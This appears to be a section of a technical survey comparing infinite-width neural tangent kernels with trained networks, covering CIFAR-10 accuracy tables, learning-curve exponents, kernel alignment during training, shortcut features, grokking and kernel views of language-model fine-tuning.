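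A second test kept the high frequencies and replaced the low ones with Gaussian noise of the same covariance, so the directions with the most variance no longer carried information about the label. The kernels again lost more accuracy than the networks, both for fully connected networks on Fashion-MNIST and for a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10.

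## Kernel predictions compared with networks trained in practice

Real images lack the exact structure of parities or single-index targets, so only experiments can show how much a trained network gains from changing its features. On CIFAR-10, this gain depends strongly on the architecture. Infinite-width kernels of fully connected networks match or outperform the networks themselves, unless training includes altered copies of the images. Kernels of convolutional networks usually do worse than well-trained convolutional networks.

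### Fully connected networks on CIFAR-10

*Finite Versus Infinite Neural Networks* (Lee, Schoenholz and colleagues, 2020) compared networks and kernels under matched conditions. Fully connected ReLU networks with three layers of 2,048 units, trained with small gradient steps and no regularisation, classified 46% to 48% of the test images correctly. The infinite-width tangent kernel classified 58% correctly.

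Most of this gap comes from the random starting weights. Each network keeps some of its random initial output throughout training, whereas the kernel prediction is an average over all possible starting weights. Subtracting the initial output raised the networks' accuracy to between 52% and 53%, and averaging the outputs of 64 networks raised it to 58%, the same as the kernel's.

Weight decay, large steps and early stopping together brought a single network to 55%, still below the kernel. But when Lee and colleagues added shifted and mirrored copies of the training images, the best network reached 69%, compared with 62% for the best kernel.

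The kernel's disadvantage here is partly computational. A network can train on a new randomly altered copy of each image in every pass, but a kernel method has to add each copy to its kernel matrix. In *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023) spread the computation over many machines and enlarged the training set 20-fold. The fully connected kernel then reached 64.1% accuracy. With two million synthetic images from CIFAR-5m instead, it reached 69.9%.

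These networks are deeper than the two-layer network in the bounds. Ghorbani and colleagues made the closest comparison for two-layer networks, using Fashion-MNIST, where the network and the kernels started with similar accuracy.

### Convolutional networks on CIFAR-10

A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. Many such networks end with global average pooling, which averages each feature over all positions, so the output barely depends on where an object appears.

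*On Exact Computation with an Infinitely Wide Neural Net* (Arora, Du and colleagues, 2019) gave the first efficient algorithm for computing the tangent kernels of these networks exactly. With pooling and 11 layers, the kernel reached 77.4% accuracy and the network 82.9%. Neither used data augmentation or batch normalisation, a common way of rescaling hidden units during training.

Without pooling, the kernel's accuracy stayed between 64% and 66% at every depth from 3 to 21 layers, while the network's rose from 60% to 76%. The three-layer network did worse than its kernel, but it never fitted its training set.

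Lee and colleagues suggest that the kernel's lack of progress comes from its inability to benefit from shared filters. In the infinite-width limit without pooling, it makes no difference whether a network uses the same filters at every position or separate ones. A finite network can benefit from sharing, but apparently only when training takes it far from the kernel regime. With small steps and no regularisation, their network without pooling reached at most 61% accuracy, below the kernel's 67%. Weight decay and early stopping raised the network's accuracy to 76%.

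The next table collects the comparisons. "Plain" means small steps with no regularisation or augmentation. Where there are two values, they come from different weight scalings or training settings.

| Architecture | Training | Kernel | Network | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Plain | 58% | 46–48% | Lee and colleagues |
| Fully connected | Augmented | 64.1% | 65.3–69.4% | Adlam and colleagues |
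| Convolutional, no pooling | Plain | 67% | 57–61% | Lee and colleagues |
| Convolutional, no pooling | Augmented | 81.3% | 83.9–85.6% | Adlam and colleagues |
| Convolutional, pooling | Plain | 77% | 80–81% | Lee and colleagues |
| Myrtle, pooling | Augmented | 91.2% | 96.0% | Adlam and colleagues |

On CIFAR-10, the kernel of Myrtle, a ten-layer convolutional architecture, has an error rate of 8.8%, compared with 4.0% for the trained network. The gap widens from 4.8 to 10.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10.1, a separate test set of similar images, where the kernel's error rate is 20.6% and the network's is 10.2%.

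The kernel also requires a lot of computation and memory. According to Adlam and colleagues, computing the Myrtle kernel matrix for CIFAR-10 takes about 300 GPU hours, compared with less than a minute for a Gaussian kernel. The matrix for five million images fills about 100 terabytes.

Later papers still describe the accuracy gap as a problem. *Depth-induced NTK* (2025) reports that applying the infinite-width kernel to deep networks either noticeably reduces performance or requires unnatural initialisation. *Kernel Reboot* (2026) attributes the poor performance to the fixed features.

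### Different learning-curve exponents

Comparing errors at a single sample size can mislead, because two error curves may cross. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, compared how quickly the errors fall as the training set size n grows. They trained a Myrtle network to tell dogs from horses in CIFAR-5m and fitted a power law n^(−b) to the test error.

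| Model | Exponent b | Data needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|
| Expanded model of the finite network | 0.185 | 42 times |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 26 times |
| Trained network | 0.307 | 10 times |

If these power laws continue, the network's advantage grows without limit as the sample size increases, so no constant correction to the kernel's predicted error could account for it.

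The result held under several changes to network width and training. The exponent was 0.276 at a quarter of the width and 0.279 at 16 times the width. Tripling the step size gave 0.333, and dividing it by ten gave 0.262. Using all the data in every step, removing momentum, or training without early stopping left the exponent between 0.29 and 0.31.

Vyas and colleagues scaled the network's output as the theory requires, so the network must eventually behave like the kernel as its width grows. Making it wider must therefore make it worse at some point. With 4,000 training images, the network's error first fell with width, then rose towards that of the infinite-width kernel. The rise was clearer in a second task, classifying house numbers as odd or even, which used 1,000 training images and networks with up to 4,096 channels per layer. The expanded model's error kept falling towards the kernel's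 as width grew.

These experiments cover two binary image tasks and convolutional networks. Vyas and colleagues do not claim that the exponents differ for every dataset and architecture.

### How the kernel changes during training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured when a network acquires its useful features. They trained a network normally for some time, then froze its gradient features and trained only the linearized model. They repeated this with different switching points to see how good the kernel was at each stage.

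For a ResNet20, a small residual network, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the kernel changed rapidly at first and outperformed the initial kernel by a factor of 3 within three to four passes through the data. It then changed at a steady rate. Switching to the expanded model after 15% to 45% of training was enough to match the fully trained network. Other convolutional networks behaved similarly.

Vyas and colleagues, by contrast, took the kernel at different times, used each one to fit the whole training set, and found that test error kept improving at a constant rate through most of training. The two studies used different losses and weight scalings, which may affect when the kernel becomes good enough.

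The kernel also becomes more aligned with the labels. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues divided the CIFAR-10 images into two groups of five classes and projected the label vector onto the top 50 eigenvectors of the kernel matrix for 12,000 training images. The table gives the projection's length as a share of the label vector's length.

| Network | Before training | After training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
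| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 26.0% | 63.6% | 67.6% |
| LeNet, a small convolutional network | 25.8% | 83.0% | 75.0% |
| ResNet18 | 22.7% | 96.7% | 81.4% |

In terms of squared length, as in the earlier formulas, the share for ResNet18 rises from 5% to 94%.

Most of the change is specific to the target. After a LeNet learned the sign of the 500th eigenfunction of its initial kernel, that function's alignment had grown far more than that of any other of the first 1,000 eigenfunctions. The relative alignments of the others hardly changed.

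### Silent alignment

The kernel can take on its final shape before the training loss falls noticeably. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan called this silent alignment. One example is a two-layer linear network, f(x) = a·Wx, whose starting weights are all small.

Suppose that the inputs have variance 1 in every direction, and the target is β·x with β of length 1. While the output is close to zero, gradient descent changes the weights according to

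dW/dt = aβᵀ and da/dt = Wβ.

The vectors a and Wβ therefore grow together exponentially, while the parts of W that act on directions other than β stay small. If all these vectors start with length 0.01, then after a and Wβ have grown tenfold, the output is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 times the target and the loss has fallen by only 2%.

The kernel is ‖a‖² x·x' + (Wx)·(Wx'). At the start, all linear functions have about the same eigenvalue, because both terms weight all directions equally. After the tenfold growth, the first term still weights them equally, but the second depends almost entirely on β·x. The target's eigenvalue is now 0.02 and the others are about 0.01. All of these eigenvalues grow another hundredfold as the network fits the target, and the ratio of the target's eigenvalue to the others stays close to 2.

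Multiplying a kernel by a constant changes how quickly it fits the labels, but not the function it ends up with. The network's output stayed near zero until its kernel had stopped changing except in scale, so the trained network closely matches an exact fit with its final kernel, even though its features changed a great deal. This argument requires small initial weights and inputs that vary about equally in all directions.

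### Large steps and the edge of stability

Step size also affects alignment. A gradient step of size η multiplies the residual along an eigenvector by 1 − ηλ_i, so the error along that eigenvector grows if λ_i exceeds 2/η. In practice, the largest eigenvalue of a network's kernel often rises to about 2/η and then fluctuates around it, which is known as the edge of stability.

In *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025) trained networks with different step sizes until they reached about the same loss. Networks trained with larger steps ended with higher kernel-target alignment, and the labels lay more along the kernel's leading eigenvectors. This held for a four-layer fully connected network and a small vision Transformer on about 2,000 images from two CIFAR-10 classes, and also for a two-layer linear network.

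The alignment rose fastest while the sharpness, which is roughly proportional to the kernel's largest eigenvalue, was falling. In the fully connected network, the alignment rose by 0.003 to 0.007 per step during these periods. While the sharpness was rising, the average change in alignment was between −0.0014 and +0.0003 per step.

The linear network suggests a reason. After a short initial phase from small weights, its predictions on the training inputs are cv, where c is the size of the output weights and v is a vector determined by the first layer. Its kernel matrix is

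c²XᵀX + vvᵀ,

where the columns of X are the training inputs. Once the network fits the labels, v = y/c and the second term becomes yyᵀ/c². If the first term is responsible for the large top eigenvalue, c has to shrink for the sharpness to fall. Halving c² halves the first term and doubles the second, and yyᵀ is the matrix with perfect kernel-target alignment.

Jiang and colleagues also computed yᵀK⁻¹y with the changing kernel, after normalising it. The value dropped suddenly when the sharpness fell, and dropped further with larger steps. The test loss also improved after these periods. This supports using yᵀK⁻¹y to describe how well the current features suit the labels, but it does not establish a generalisation guarantee.

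### Why a trained kernel gives no advance bound

A kernel taken after training often predicts well because training has, in effect, added the target function g to the kernel's features. Suppose training changes the kernel from K(x,x') to K(x,x') + g(x)g(x'). A weight vector of length 1 then represents g, so the squared kernel norm of g is at most 1. Under the initial kernel, a degree-2 target with mean square 1 in 100 dimensions had a squared norm of about 32,000.

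The trouble is that training can do the same for labels that have no pattern. If the kernel matrix gains the term yyᵀ, then yᵀH⁻¹y changes from some value q to

q/(1 + q),

which is below 1 for any labels. The added term also raises each diagonal entry of the matrix by 1, to 3/2. Substituting these values into the Rademacher calculation gives a main term below 2√(1.5/n), or 0.024 for 10,000 examples. If the labels were coin flips, the true error rate would be 50%.

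The calculation fails because the Rademacher bound requires features chosen without looking at the labels. Using separate examples for the final fit would make it valid, but it would cover only that second stage and would require training the network first. It could not predict how many examples the network needs to find good features.

Vyas and colleagues trained networks on between 1,000 and about one million images, then used each network's final kernel to fit 500 images. The kernels kept improving as the networks' training sets grew. When the researchers instead fixed the number of images used to learn the kernel and fitted the kernel to increasingly large samples, its learning curve still had a worse exponent than the network's.

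### Ranking tasks and comparing models

In experiments by Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues, alignment with the initial kernel ranked tasks by difficulty, but the expanded models outperformed the networks on the eigenfunction tasks. Changing the features during training can hurt performance when the initial kernel already suits the task.

In one experiment, they trained three models to predict the sign of the 400th eigenfunction of a ResNet18's initial kernel on CIFAR-10 images: the network itself, an expanded model with the initial kernel, and an expanded model with the trained network's kernel. The model with the trained network's kernel fitted the training labels much faster than the one with the initial kernel, but its test accuracy was much lower, close to the network's. Only the kernel differed between the two expanded models, so the kernel's change during training explains both the faster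 fitting and the overfitting.

Kernels taken after only a few passes through the data did much worse on this task than the initial kernel. On the task with ordinary image classes, the same kind of change in the kernel greatly improved accuracy for some networks.

The networks did better on the linear targets. For Gaussian inputs and a unit vector u, the alignment of the target u·x is the squared length of Mu, where M is the average derivative of the gradient features with respect to the input. This alignment is the same for every direction u in a very wide two-layer fully connected network, but it varies a lot in a convolutional network, where directions with low alignment are harder to learn.

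Which model is more accurate can also change within one family of tasks. On MNIST digits, the accuracy curves of LeNet and its expanded model crossed around the 500th eigenfunction.

### Shortcut features

Alignment is measured on the training distribution, so a feature can have a large eigenvalue and still be the wrong one to learn. A shortcut feature predicts the label for most training examples but not in general. In the Waterbirds dataset, for example, the background is a shortcut feature because 95% of the waterbirds in the training images appear in front of water.

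Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, analysed a linear network whose inputs form clusters. If the cluster means are orthogonal, the eigenvalue for the direction of a cluster's mean is

s² + π‖μ‖²,

where s² is the average variance within clusters, π the share of examples in that cluster and μ its mean. Suppose that one cluster holds 95% of the examples and another 5%, that both means have length 1, and that s² is 0.1. The eigenvalues are 1.05 and 0.15, so the network learns the direction of the common cluster seven times as fast.

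The imbalance remains after training. At the mean of each cluster, the label has size 1, but the best linear predictor's output has size π‖μ‖²/(s² + π‖μ‖²), which is 0.90 for the common cluster and 0.33 for the rare one. If s² were 0.001, these values would be 0.999 and 0.98, so the remaining imbalance depends on the variation within clusters.

The second result is about the best predictor under squared error, so it does not assume fixed features. Lim and colleagues also show that the preference can persist when training penalises large outputs, so the network's tendency to maximise its margin cannot be the only cause of shortcuts.

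The proofs cover only linear networks. In two-layer convolutional ReLU networks, the components with the largest eigenvalues responded mainly to the background in Waterbirds and to an artificial corner patch in a modified MNIST. In experiments with a ResNet-18 on real images, shortcut labels also lay more along the top eigenfunctions, although they predict the true labels less well.

### Grokking and weight decay

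In grokking, a network fits its training data early but predicts new examples correctly only after thousands more steps. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (Pracher, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) attributes this delayed improvement to a slow change in the kernel, triggered by weight decay.

Consider a two-layer ReLU network without biases, with both layers trained. Its output is a product of two layers of weights, so shrinking all weights by 1% shrinks the output by about 2%. Weight decay of strength ρ therefore pulls the prediction u along an eigenvector towards zero at a rate 2ρu, while the data pull it towards its label component y at a rate λ_i(y − u). The two balance when the unfitted share of y is

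2ρ/(λ_i + 2ρ).

With 2ρ = 0.01, this share is 1% for an eigenvalue of 1 but 50% for an eigenvalue of 0.01. Every label can be predicted correctly while a large error remains along directions with small eigenvalues.

That remaining error keeps changing the features. Pracher and colleagues follow one direction that matters for the task and assume that correcting the error along it also increases the direction's eigenvalue. Under this assumption, the eigenvalue grows until weight decay balances the growth, which takes a number of steps proportional to 1/(ηρ). The network classifies a new input correctly only once the output for the correct class exceeds the others, so steady growth can produce a sudden rise in accuracy.

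They tested this on addition modulo a prime, where the network must output the remainder of a sum. For a network with one hidden layer and the prime 97, periodic patterns in the kernel kept sharpening between steps 3,000 and 20,000, although training accuracy was level for much of that time. In a grid of 7,560 such networks for the prime 23, the delay grew in proportion to 1/(ηρ). A smaller grid of Transformers, which the theory does not cover, showed the same scaling.

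The timing alone does not prove that features changed. Pracher and colleagues cite Xu and colleagues, who report that ridge regression with fixed features also groks, and Kim, who derives the same 1/(ηρ) scale for linear models. The sharpening of the kernel is better evidence, but it was observed on one simple task with a known periodic structure. The formulas for the boundaries between grokking and failure also contain constants fitted to the results.

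### Small datasets and fine-tuning

The fixed-kernel approximation works better when the weights do not have to move far. On a two-group version of CIFAR-10, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that networks and their linearized versions performed similarly on small training sets. The networks did better mostly on larger training sets, where their weights also moved further from their starting values.

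Kernels can also be competitive on larger datasets when there is no well-established network design or no data augmentation. Adlam and colleagues predicted how mutations affect a viral protein, using 82,000 to 284,000 examples. Their kernels beat the best published results on three of six data splits and did worse on the rest. The largest gain raised the rank correlation with measured values from 0.48 to 0.64. On a set of about 350,000 training molecules, a kernel had an average precision of 0.265, compared with 0.202 and 0.227 for two basic graph networks and 0.301 for the best network.

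On Tiny ImageNet, with 100,000 training images in 200 classes, the Myrtle kernel reached 44.7% without augmentation. Published results for two networks, also without augmentation, were 43.1% and 45.4%.

Fine-tuning, which continues the training of a pretrained network on a new task, is another favourable case. The relevant gradient features are those of the pretrained network, and a new task that resembles the old one should align well with them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues argue that the weights then need to move only a short distance, and that the expansion around the pretrained weights stays accurate.

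Malladi and colleagues tested this idea on language models in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2023). Across 14 language tasks, they found that fine-tuning often behaved like training with a fixed kernel when a prompt turned the task into predicting a missing word. To classify a film review, for example, the model can fill the gap in "It was ___" with "great" or "terrible". It can then reuse what it learned about predicting words and needs no new output layer with random weights. The result did not hold for every task, and a task unrelated to the pretraining would again require the weights to change a lot.
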